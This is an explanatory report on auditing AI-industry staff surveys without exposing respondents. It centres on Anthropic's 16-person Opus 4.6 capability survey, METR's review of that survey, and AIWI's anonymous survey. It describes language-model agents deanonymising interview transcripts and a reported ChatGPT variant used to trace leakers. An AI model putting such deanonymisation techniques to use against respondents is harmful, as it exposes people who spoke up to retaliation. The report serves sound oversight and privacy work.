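# Verifying aggregate survey statistics from AI developers' staff without identifying respondents

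## What has to be checked, and what can identify a respondent

AI developers and groups that watch them sometimes publish figures about what the developers' staff think. For example, a developer reports that none of 16 staff believed its new model met a danger threshold, or an open letter claims a certain number of signatures from inside the industry. Such a figure is an *aggregate*, meaning a count, share or mean that summarises many people's answers. The *surveyor* is whoever collects the answers and publishes the aggregate, and may be the employer or an outside body. These figures now serve as evidence in arguments about AI safety, yet few outsiders can check them. The obvious check is to go back to the people who answered, but they often have good reasons to stay unnamed.

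### Why outsiders ask staff, and what staff stand to lose

Employees see systems and working practices that outsiders do not. They can notice a safety problem while a model is still in development or testing, as Coventry University's *AI whistleblowers* points out. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen unnamed sources for the claim that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. "Many" could mean thirty people or half a company, and a survey could provide a number.

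Many staff will not say such things in public. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned about the technology, one colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. Money is one reason. OpenAI employs most of its staff at will, so it can dismiss them without giving a reason, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that dismissal could cost them lucrative future payouts. OpenAI's exit agreements once restricted former employees too. AIWI, the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, relays a claim from the forum LessWrong that these agreements barred more than 500 former employees for life from criticising the company, under threat of losing equity they had already earned.

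Contracts are another reason. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain have a contract clause that forbids them to criticise the company for life. A Google executive told staff in October 2026 that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and Google has dropped the post-employment part for new hires, but existing contracts have not changed. British law voids such a clause where it would block a protected disclosure, which is roughly information in the public interest about crimes, legal breaches or dangers to health and safety. Ticking a survey box conveys an opinion and hardly any information, so it may well fall outside that protection. The clause can also deter people even if a court would not uphold it. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About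 Risks* reported that the two current employees who discussed it with The Washington Post did so anonymously because they feared action from the company.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% named fear of an industry blacklist and 40% named fear of losing equity. These are aggregate statistics of the kind this report considers, and a reader cannot tell from them who answered, how the agency found the respondents or whether they work where they claim to.

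### Anonymous and confidential surveys

In an *anonymous* survey, nobody, including the surveyor, can link an answer to a person. In a *confidential* survey, the surveyor can make that link but promises not to reveal it. People often use the two words interchangeably, but confidential answers can be exposed despite the promise. A surveyor who emails every employee a personal survey link ends up with a file of names and answers, which a hacker can steal, a court can order released, or new management can decide to open. An anonymous survey creates no such file, but the surveyor then has no simple way to tell whether two answers came from the same person.

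Polling stations avoid some of this by having officials tick names off a list at the door while voters put unnamed ballots in a box. As long as the list and the ballots are kept separate, officials know who voted but not how. AIWI offered a partial version of this in its 2026 survey of staff at six AI companies. Respondents could leave contact details, which AIWI said it would store apart from their answers. Respondents have to take such an assurance on trust, just as readers have to trust the final figure. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that current and former AI employees have asked for something stronger, a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with boards and regulators.

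### Five checks on one figure

Suppose a developer has 400 eligible staff. The list of those people is the *roster*. The surveyor asks them whether the company should delay its next model, 120 answer, and 78 of those say yes. The surveyor publishes the result as 65%.

A *record* is one respondent's stored answers, with or without a name attached. An *auditor*, someone other than the surveyor, checks the aggregate against the records. To vouch for the 65%, an auditor would need to establish five things, and someone could cheat on each.

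| Check | What has to be true | One way to cheat | The honest result behind "78 of 120" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Only people on the roster answered | Twenty outsiders pose as staff and say yes | 58 of 100 (58%) |
| Uniqueness | Each person answered once | One employee sends in eleven yes answers | 68 of 110 (62%) |
| Integrity | The records match what respondents said | The surveyor turns 18 noes into yeses | 60 of 120 (50%) |
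| Completeness | The surveyor dropped no answers | The surveyor deletes 36 noes | 78 of 156 (50%) |
| Tabulation | The published sum is right | The records hold 68 yeses and the surveyor prints 78 | 68 of 120 (57%) |

Tabulation is by far the easiest to check. The surveyor hands over 120 records without names, and the auditor adds them up. This proves very little on its own, because a surveyor who had invented all 120 records would pass. Checking eligibility and uniqueness requires a comparison with the roster. The employer normally writes the roster, so an employer who wants favorable results can leave out contractors or a team it expects to be critical before the survey starts. Completeness is hard to check because a deleted answer leaves no gap in the file, and only the surveyor and the employee who sent the answer are sure to know about it.

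### What the records cannot settle

A survey can pass all five checks and still mislead, because respondents may not mean what they say. Someone who suspects that management will see the answers may give safe ones, and someone who wants to put pressure on the company may exaggerate. AIWI tried to weaken the second motive by telling respondents that it would not rank companies, so that making an employer look better or worse would achieve nothing. Nobody could tell from the records whether this worked.

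The wording of a question may also strongly affect the result. "Should the company delay its next model?" and "Should the company delay its next model if a rival would then release first?" would probably get different percentages of yes answers from the same 400 people. Surveys of AI researchers, a much wider group than the staff of a few developers, show how much results can differ between approaches. AI Impacts, a research group, asked about human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was a 10% chance, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* instead sorted the concerns that nearly 4,000 researchers had stated, and found that most of them were concerned with everyday problems in how people use AI. Both findings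 could be accurate, because people asked generally about their concerns may not mention extinction, even if they would give it a probability when asked. Some researchers have suggested that funding influenced the framing of an AI Impacts survey, since the group took money from funders who had also backed campaigns on AI's existential risks, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. An audit of the answers could not determine whether it did.

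In the running example, 280 of the 400 people did not answer. Support for a delay among all 400 could therefore be anywhere from 19.5%, if all of the 280 would have said no, to 89.5%, if all of them would have said yes. The true figure is presumably less extreme than either, but it can't be worked out from the 65% alone. Even the direction of the error is hard to guess, because worried employees might be the most eager to answer or the most afraid to. Low response is normal in this field. SMARTmania reports that about a tenth of the people approached for the AI Impacts survey responded. The same article describes video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research held with twelve current and former staff of AI companies. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say.

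### Who might attack the survey

The employer may want to identify respondents, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes a method it could use. When a news article about internal matters appears, OpenAI's security team reportedly feeds the text to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email, and the system lists the files or channels that contained the information and who had access to them. The account comes from one unnamed source, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anybody this way. Still, none of the steps is unusual, and a company could run a survey comment through the same process.

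The surveyor may want a particular result. A campaign group might prefer alarming findings and a developer might prefer reassuring ones, and either can get them by choosing which question to ask, whom to include on the roster or which answers to keep. An employer that surveys its own staff is the least able to reassure anyone, because it may want both to influence the result and to learn who gave which answers.

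Outsiders may pose as staff to skew the result or make trouble. AIWI guards against this partly by asking about trivia that only someone inside the company would know. A reader may also combine published tables to work out what one person said, without access to anything secret.

### Identification by subtraction

Suppose the surveyor publishes the overall result, 78 yes out of 120, and later a second table that leaves out the legal team, 77 yes out of 119. The tables differ by one respondent and one yes, so the legal team's only respondent said yes. Any colleague who knows which lawyer took part now knows that this lawyer wants the model delayed.

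Publishing percentages without counts would not hide the lawyer's answer. The second table's 77 of 119 rounds to 65%. If the lawyer had said no, the table would show 78 of 119, which rounds to 66%. Anyone who knows how many people answered can recover the exact count from the rounded figure and work out what the lawyer said.

Surveyors commonly guard against this by withholding any *small cell*, a table entry based on so few people that it can reveal one person's answer. Blind, an app on which professionals post anonymously, left companies with fewer than ten responses out of its company-level results in a 2026 survey of workers in India, according to Mint's *More than half of India's AI workers expect layoffs soon*. A rule like that would suppress a separate row for the legal team but allow both of the tables above, because 120 and 119 are well above ten. Respondents can also use their own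 answers to work out other people's. If two lawyers answer and the tables differ by two people and one yes, each lawyer learns the other's answer. A unanimous result reveals everyone's answer however large the group is, so if thirty people in a team answer and all say yes, everyone knows what each of them said. Some statistical agencies add random noise to their totals so that a difference of one no longer reliably reveals a person's answer.

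### Comments, job details and logs

Free-text answers reveal more about respondents than tables do. In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of an AI tool's interviews with 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to pick out the 24 scientists who discussed a published work, then had an AI agent with web search look for each work. Li confirmed the work in six cases. Some of the six were single-author theses, which identify the interviewee outright. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

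Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran a different agent on 33 of the scientists. It proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine of them correct, though they had to check the matches by hand and say that nobody can fully confirm the accuracy. Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it considered the redaction a courtesy, not a privacy safeguard.

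These were long conversations about research that was often already public, and a two-line answer in a staff survey reveals much less. But an employer can compare that answer with better material than the open web. It knows who works on which project, and it may hold years of every employee's messages.

A few job details can narrow a response to a handful of people. A survey that asks which of ten teams, four grades and three offices a person belongs to has 120 possible combinations of answers. A roster of 400 people averages about 3.3 people per combination, and the 120 respondents average one per combination.

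Even a survey that asks for no personal information can leave records that help identify respondents. The surveyor's server usually logs when each answer arrived and from which network address, and the employer's network may log which laptop contacted which site and when. Anyone with both logs can match them to link an answer to a laptop. Encryption hides the content of an answer in transit, but the employer can still see that a certain laptop connected to the survey at 14:32. Software on the laptop can also record the answer before it is encrypted. Meta has been installing software on its US staff's work computers that captures keystrokes, clicks and occasional screenshots, according to iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*. Meta says it uses the data only to train AI models, but data collected for one purpose can still reach the wrong people. In June, Washenko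 (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that Meta was pausing the programme after it had let the whole company see sensitive data.

AIWI recommends that respondents use a personal device and a private network, which should keep most metadata from their employer. It is less clear what AIWI itself collects. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its survey page, but says further down that it monitors metadata on survey completion to catch impostors. The two statements may refer to different data. Still, any surveyor who wanted to exclude impostors without identifying respondents would face the same conflict.

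### The link between answer and person

Checking is easy when each answer is linked to a person. An auditor with a file of 120 names beside 120 answers can compare the names with the roster, look for repeats, call twenty respondents to ask what they said, and call some of the other 280 staff to ask whether they answered too. But if the employer gets the file, it can see how each of the 120 answered. Destroying the names mostly removes that danger, but it leaves the auditor with 120 rows that anyone could have typed. Cryptographers have built tools that allow some of the checking without the file of names.

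A *commitment* is a published code that fixes a record without revealing it. Software combines an answer with a long random number and turns the pair into a code, which the surveyor publishes when the survey closes. Without the random number, a snooper could compute the codes for "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. In practice, nobody can work out the answer from the code, and the surveyor can't later find a different answer that produces the same code. An auditor who is shown the answer and the random number can therefore detect any change made since publication. The auditor can't detect changes the surveyor made before publishing the codes, unless the respondents made the codes themselves or could check them.

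A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind woman has a red ball and a green ball that she thinks are identical. She shows them to a friend with normal sight, swaps them or leaves them behind her back, and shows them again, and the friend tells her whether she swapped. Someone who was guessing would be right half the time, and would have less than one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers she is convinced that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which one is red. Digital versions let an employee prove that she is one of the 400 people on the roster without showing which one. A token that does this is an *anonymous credential*. A surveyor could likewise prove that the 120 sealed answers contain 78 yeses without opening any of them. Each proof covers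 only the exact statement, so if the employer has added fifty friends to the roster, their proofs will also be accepted.

*Secure computation* allows several parties to compute a result from their inputs without showing those inputs to one another. It often relies on *secret sharing*, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing about it until enough of them are combined. In the staff survey, each respondent's device could turn a yes into two random-looking numbers that add up to one, and a no into two that add up to zero. It would send one number to a server at a university and the other to a server at a staff association. Each server would publish the sum of the numbers it received, and the two sums would add up to 78, the number of yes answers, without anyone having held a list of answers. The method fails if the two servers pool what they received, and it needs an extra safeguard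 against a respondent who sends numbers that add up to fifty instead of zero or one. Because the total is exact, a second run without the legal team would still give 77 of 119, and subtraction would still reveal the lawyer's answer.

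## Anthropic's survey of 16 staff and METR's review of it

When Anthropic released the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to judge whether the model could do the job of a junior researcher at the company. It asked 16 of its technical staff and reported that none believed the model could. That spring, the nonprofit METR, which tests what AI models can do without human help, examined the claim. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. Together, the two organisations published enough for an outsider to trace the figure from the first answers to the corrected count.

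### Why sixteen answers mattered

Anthropic has a policy that ties a model's safeguards to its capabilities. A model crosses one of the policy's thresholds, AI R&D-4, if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic worries that such a model might speed up AI research so much that the company's methods for assessing and limiting risk would stop working. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must describe in writing the harm that could come from the model pursuing its own goals, and how the company has reduced that risk.

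Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document that accompanied the model's release, gives the scores. In one test, the model used experimental tooling to make a piece of low-level code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup represents about 40 hours of expert work. On a set of small research projects modelled on its own researchers' work, the model scored 0.612. A score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic confidently rule out the threshold. These tests cover fairly short, well-defined tasks, so passing them doesn't prove that a model could replace a researcher. But the tests can't rule out that possibility once a model has passed them, and Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's opinion instead.

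The survey appeared again in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader assessment of how the company's models might contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated R&D was very low. The other evidence it listed was weak: the tests that the model had already passed, a set of software problems of which it solved slightly under half, and an estimate, in which Anthropic had low confidence, that AI progress had been fairly steady over the previous year.

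Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could cross it. It also chose to write a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as the policy requires for models above the threshold. The model would therefore have received that extra scrutiny even if the survey result had been mistaken, but a mistaken result would still have undermined the public claim that the risk was very low.

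### From five yeses to none

Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements in tooling and *scaffolding*. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. The lowest answer staff could choose was that this was unlikely, which the form defined as a chance below 50%.

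Eleven people chose "unlikely". Three said replacement was likely with such improvements, and two said it was already possible with the tools the model had. At this stage, five of the 16 (31%) thought the model met the threshold or soon would.

Anthropic contacted all five directly because, it said, several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes. Some had said that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it had barely raised their own productivity. Anthropic reported afterward that each of the five had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The Risk Report summarizes the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The table containing that sentence omits the five original answers, though nearby text refers readers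 to the system card, which gives them.

While METR was reviewing the Risk Report, Anthropic told it that one of the five had not directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this answer as a no because the person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that this made the published sentence inaccurate. It proposed saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

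| Version of the result | Unlikely (under 50%) | Likely within three months | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After follow-up, as Anthropic reported it | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After follow-up, as METR corrected it | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic's explanation is plausible. An employee who says that a model can't manage a week's work but could replace a researcher has probably misread one of the two questions, so asking what they meant is sensible. But Anthropic describes doing this only for people whose answers implied higher risk. Some of the eleven who said "unlikely" may have misread the question too, and nobody reports having asked them.

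In the running example, suppose that eight of the 78 people who said yes to a delay misread the question, as did eight of the 42 who said no. The errors cancel out, so 65% is correct. A surveyor who telephones only the yes group will find eight errors, move eight people to no and publish 70 of 120, or 58%. That figure would be wrong even though each correction was accurate.

Two statements in the system card also appear to conflict. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate the role with current or near-future scaffolding, and in the next paragraph that some respondents felt it already could, given sufficiently powerful scaffolding. Both may be true, because the survey form asked only about "modest" improvements. A respondent could think that modest improvements would not be enough but that a large engineering effort would be. The Risk Report dropped the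 word "modest", and METR pointed out that this made the survey result sound slightly stronger than it was.

### METR's other objections

METR graded each problem it found as "minor", "significant" or "critical". A minor issue was very unlikely to change the Risk Report's main conclusion, a significant one introduced meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and a critical one was likely to affect the main conclusion. METR graded the miscounted answer and the choice of answer options as significant, and it graded no problem as critical.

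An employee who put the chance of replacement at 45% had to tick the same box as one who put it at zero. The published result would have been the same if all fifteen had privately thought 40%, which is not a very low chance of crossing a danger threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as under 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. Either change would take no extra effort and would have made the 16 answers much more informative.

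METR also doubted whether staff could judge the matter well, because its randomised trials of how AI tools affect software developers' productivity had left it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially doubtful about asking people how good a model might become with better tooling when they had not used that model much. Anthropic noted in the Risk Report that staff had based their answers partly on using earlier versions of Opus 4.6. METR asked Anthropic to describe in future what access respondents had and for how long.

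METR considered the survey's framing a minor issue. Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that their answers were a main input into ruling in or out ASL-4, the next level of safeguards in its policy. The key question was in a table about the capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR accepted that telling respondents what a survey is for can be appropriate, but thought the title and opening might nudge them towards answers that ruled the level out, and the table's label might lead them to understate what the model could do. A surveyor can test for such effects by giving half the respondents a neutral version, but with eight people in each half, the test would detect only a very large effect.

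METR also considered the sample size of 16 and the selective follow-up minor issues. It noted that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, but that nothing in the summaries it received suggested strong pressure in this case. Calling the follow-up a minor issue still seems generous, because it changed the result from five yeses to none.

METR raised two further objections that would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic treated full automation of a researcher's job as the point where danger begins, but METR replied that AI could greatly speed up progress well before that. For example, models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of the research. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons development.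 METR thought this likely but wanted an argument for it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests of the model supported this conclusion, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed if the Risk Report had been its only evidence.

### What METR saw, and on what terms

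Anthropic gave METR an unpublished document with the list of survey questions, details of the follow-ups, an internal review of the Risk Report and some results from its monitoring of how fast its models were improving. METR could ask Anthropic staff questions in a shared Slack channel. It also drew on unpublished material from an earlier review of a different Anthropic report. METR judged that the Risk Report's summary of the survey was generally consistent with what it had received, apart from the problems described above.

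METR does not report seeing the individual records or a list of the people Anthropic had invited, or speaking with any respondent. It says it received only summaries of the five follow-ups. METR therefore compared a short summary with a longer one, both written by Anthropic.

METR learned about the missing answer because Anthropic disclosed it. If Anthropic had told METR that all five had clearly changed their answers to no, none of the steps that METR describes would have exposed the error. The episode is decent evidence that Anthropic was candid with its reviewer, at least on this point, but much weaker evidence that the review would catch a developer that wanted to mislead.

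Anthropic and METR had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, mainly so that it could remove sensitive information. It removed nothing, and METR could have told readers if it had. Because the two organisations were still piloting the process, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which METR hopes to do without in future. Under such an arrangement, the most damaging reviews might never appear. However, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never been published.

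METR began its review on 6 March 2026, sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, and delivered two final versions on 27 April. METR (2026) announced the results on 8 May, about three months after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. This was too late to influence the release decision, but the review could still correct the public record.

### The survey against the five checks

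Outsiders probably did not compromise *eligibility*, because Anthropic knew the 16 respondents. But Anthropic chose whom to ask, and it has not published how many people it invited or how it picked them. It says only that it included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles so that the sample would not be all heavy users of the model.

Anthropic knows who the 16 respondents are, so it can check *uniqueness* by looking at a list. Outsiders still have to trust Anthropic's check, though it is hard to see what anyone would gain by letting the same employee answer twice in a survey this small.

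*Completeness* is harder to judge. If 20 people had answered and Anthropic had left out four, the system card and METR's review would look the same. There is no sign that this happened. To rule it out, METR would have needed the list of people invited and a way to ask those not counted whether they had replied.

Most of the problems concern *integrity*, because some respondents gave one answer on the form and, according to Anthropic, another in conversation. Either could better reflect what they believed. Anthropic handled this reasonably well in the system card by publishing the first answers alongside its account of the follow-ups, so readers can judge for themselves. Readers of the Risk Report learn that there were first answers only if they follow a reference to another document.

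Anthropic's tabulation was off by one. It reported sixteen "no" answers to the key question, but only fifteen of the sixteen participants had given a usable answer. METR does not report having any records it could have used to check the count, so it depended on Anthropic to mention the error.

Anthropic also had not decided in advance what result would count against the model, a gap that the five checks do not cover. It wrote that it would "broadly expect" a model above the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all areas of the company's work, but five of 16 could be many or few. When a surveyor sees the answers before deciding how to interpret them, it is hard for anyone to tell whether the result shaped the interpretation.

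The survey was not anonymous, because Anthropic could identify the five people whose answers it wanted to discuss. It may have been confidential, but readers can't know what staff were told about that. An anonymous survey would have made the follow-ups impossible, and Anthropic would have had to publish 11 noes and five yeses and then argue about what they meant. The published result was zero yeses out of 16, which, like any unanimous result, revealed what each respondent supposedly believed. That answer was the one least likely to cause friction with their employer, but if all 16 had said that the model crossed the threshold, the result would have exposed them all as contradicting the company's position.

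### How much 0 of 15 can show

Suppose that the fifteen remaining answers were sincere, and that Anthropic had drawn the fifteen people at random from its technical staff. Some of the colleagues it did not ask might still have thought that replacement was more likely than not. Call the share of all technical staff who held that view *p*. The chance that one randomly chosen person did not hold it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of fifteen did is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself fifteen times. Statisticians commonly take as an upper limit the share at which this chance drops to 5%:

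(1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

A result of 0 out of 15 is compatible with up to about 18% of staff holding the view. This is a one-sided 95% bound, so a surveyor who always calculates the limit this way will set it too low at most one time in twenty. In a company with 400 eligible staff, 18% is about 70 people. A sample this small therefore can't distinguish a company where nobody holds the view from one where about 70 people do.

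How the answers are counted matters even more. If the person who never directly answered would have said yes, the result would be 1 of 16 and the bound would rise to about 26%. If the first answers were right and the follow-ups misleading, the best estimate would be 31%, with a 95% range from 11% to 59%. Choosing between these versions depends on what the five people said in their conversations with Anthropic, not on better statistics, and no outsider has reported seeing those conversations.

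A larger sample would have narrowed the range. If nobody answers yes, it takes 59 randomly chosen respondents to bring the bound below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%. Anthropic can reach more than 16 people, since its separate productivity survey covered 132 staff. If 132 randomly chosen staff had all said no to the replacement question, the bound would have been about 2%.

But Anthropic did not draw its 16 people at random, and the bound can fail badly when a sample is unrepresentative. Suppose 100 of a company's 400 staff use the model heavily, and 30 of them think it could replace a researcher, while only 15 of the other 300 agree. In total, 45 people (11%) hold the view. A random sample of 15 lighter users would include none of them almost half the time, while a random sample of 15 heavy users would include none about once in 350 attempts. A surveyor could therefore get or avoid a zero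 largely by choosing which group to sample, without altering any answers.

A single answer can also shift the mean considerably in a group this small. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If all 16 gave an estimate and only one said 700%, leaving that person out would lower the mean to about 115%. The median is safer to quote, and Anthropic used it in the Risk Report.

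These calculations concern how many people held an opinion. They don't give the probability that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, because all of those people could be wrong.

### Earlier surveys and what followed

Anthropic had surveyed staff about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, three months earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model reports that none of the 18 participants believed it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. The participants were among the most prolific users of the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The survey supplemented automated tests, whose limit the model had only just reached. By Opus 4.6, the tests had lost most of their value for this purpose, and a survey of 16 staff had replaced them.

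The two consecutive zeros on the replacement question are weak evidence that staff opinion had not changed, because Anthropic had changed the kind of people it asked. It had a fair reason, since the people who get the most out of a model may have work that is unusually easy to automate, and asking only them could make automation look closer than it is. It also acknowledged that people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do. Productivity estimates were lower than in the earlier surveys of heavy users, as one would expect. If yes answers to the replacement question follow the same pattern, the new sample made a zero more likely just as the model was becoming more capable. Reporting heavy and light users separately would help, but in a group of 16 the subgroups would be small enough to identify people.

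METR wrote two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report. The original covers the report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will make clear that one respondent never directly answered and will restore the word "modest", so METR dropped both complaints and raised its grade for how adequately the report presented information. The higher grade depends on these promised changes and is not evidence that Anthropic made them. METR tells readers to rely on the original.

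A dated note would be the clearest way to make such a correction. Anthropic already keeps a change log in its system cards that includes even typo fixes. In December 2025, it recorded that it had moved a passage about how it selected respondents for the Opus 4.5 survey. A similar entry in the Risk Report would show readers both the old and new counts.

Readers can also use METR's advice to judge Anthropic's later surveys by looking for an answer option well below 50%, a larger sample, neutral wording, and a description of how much each respondent had used the model. Anthropic's governance leaves open whether an outsider gets to see more than the published summary. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, may request an outside review of a Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, thezvi (2026) noted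 that the trust had not requested one and urged it to do so next time.

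## Checking that unnamed people work at AI companies: a survey and an open letter

Anthropic knew who its 16 respondents were. A group outside the companies has no employee list, and many staff won't give it their names, but it still has to decide whether someone who claims to work at OpenAI really does.

AIWI faced this problem in its 2026 survey, which it developed with Coventry University. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta could take part. The core questions took about five minutes and an optional second part took ten. AIWI asked about barriers to speaking up, channels for disclosing concerns, and how companies evaluate the concerns they receive.

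### AIWI's privacy promises

AIWI told respondents that it would not use cookies or track IP addresses, and it let them skip any question, including the one about where they work. It also wrote that "no data is being recorded", which presumably means no identifying data, since a survey has to record answers.

Coventry's ethics board approved the survey's structure and questions, which is some reassurance that the plan was reasonable, but respondents still can't see what the server stores. AIWI says that it collects no metadata and also that it monitors some, and there could be a harmless explanation. An employer could match a clock time with its network log, but a record that somebody finished in six minutes and went back twice identifies nobody. If AIWI keeps the durations and discards the clock times, telling respondents so would remove the apparent contradiction.

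AIWI offered people on work devices a QR code so that they could switch to a phone. Switching keeps the answers off the work device, but by then the device has loaded AIWI's survey page, and the employer may have logged the visit. The log wouldn't prove that the visitor went on to answer.

### Four filters against a determined impostor

AIWI lists four ways of telling staff from impostors. One is "verified entry points", which means inferring something about respondents from how AIWI recruited them. AIWI gives no details, but a surveyor could give one link to a trusted contact at Anthropic and another to a contact at Meta. An answer through the Meta link would then be more credible. The contact might forward the link to anybody, though, and AIWI's public page has a button that opens the survey without a contact's link. Separate links also reduce privacy somewhat. If the contact at Meta passed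 the link to only eight colleagues, AIWI would know that each answer through it came from one of the eight.

AIWI also looks at how people move through the survey. This should catch a script that submits its answers in four seconds, or a prankster who clicks at random. It won't catch an impostor who reads the questions and answers at a normal speed, and it may flag a real engineer in a hurry.

The trivia questions are probably the best defence against strangers, but the people with the strongest motives to interfere often have links to the company. A former employee, a contractor or a journalist with good sources might already know the answers, and anyone else can open the survey, note the questions and search for the answers. AIWI could make the questions more obscure, but then some genuine staff would fail them, and a correct answer might reveal which team the respondent belongs to. The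 survey also promises that every question is optional. If that covers the trivia, an impostor can leave it blank, and AIWI must either accept unchecked responses or exclude people who relied on the promise. Respondents can also decline to name their employer, which makes it hard to test what they know about it.

AIWI scans the answers and removes contradictory ones that suggest bad faith. This check misses impostors with consistent stories and can remove honest people, who contradict themselves fairly often. If Anthropic had deleted the five respondents whose answers it followed up as anomalous, it would have reported that none of 11 staff thought the model met the threshold. This kind of screening also gives the surveyor a respectable reason to delete answers after seeing them, which makes completeness harder to verify.

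The four filters are not independent, so together they stop fewer impostors than four independent filters would. A former employee with a grudge, for example, would pass all four because she knows the company and takes the survey seriously. If the filters were independent and each stopped half of all impostors, only one impostor in sixteen would get past all of them.

Suppose that 40 impostors join the 120 staff in the running example and all 40 say yes. The survey would show 118 yeses out of 160, or 74%, when the true figure among staff is 65%. If the filters remove 30 of the impostors and wrongly remove 12 staff with typical views, about 80 yeses remain out of 118, or 68%. This large improvement depends on most of the impostors being careless, and the filters would achieve almost nothing against 40 well-informed ones.

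The measures on AIWI's list are aimed at outsiders and do little to stop a real employee from answering five times. AIWI does not use cookies or IP addresses, the usual ways to detect repeat responses, so it would have to look for suspiciously similar answers. Because the employer question is optional, a result for "six companies" could also come mostly from one of them without AIWI knowing.

AIWI said it would publish a report, but it appears not to have released any results by late October 2026. Readers could judge the report much more easily if AIWI stated how many answers it received, how many each filter removed, and what the main percentages were before and after the removals. AIWI campaigns for stronger protections for AI staff, so evidence that staff are afraid to speak would help its cause. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, AIWI's co-founder, Koch (2026),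 and two co-authors argued that nobody should take OpenAI's word about its own conduct, and some of the same caution applies to an advocacy group's unpublished records.

### What a list of names can prove

An open letter avoids part of this problem, because many signers agree to be named. On 28 July 2026, staff of several AI companies released "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The statement had 1,134 signatures on launch day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

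A GitHub user saved a plain-text copy of the list that day. The copy, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), contains 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Of these, 533 are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from other companies. Anyone can count the entries to check the total, or compare the copy with a later version to see whether a name has disappeared.

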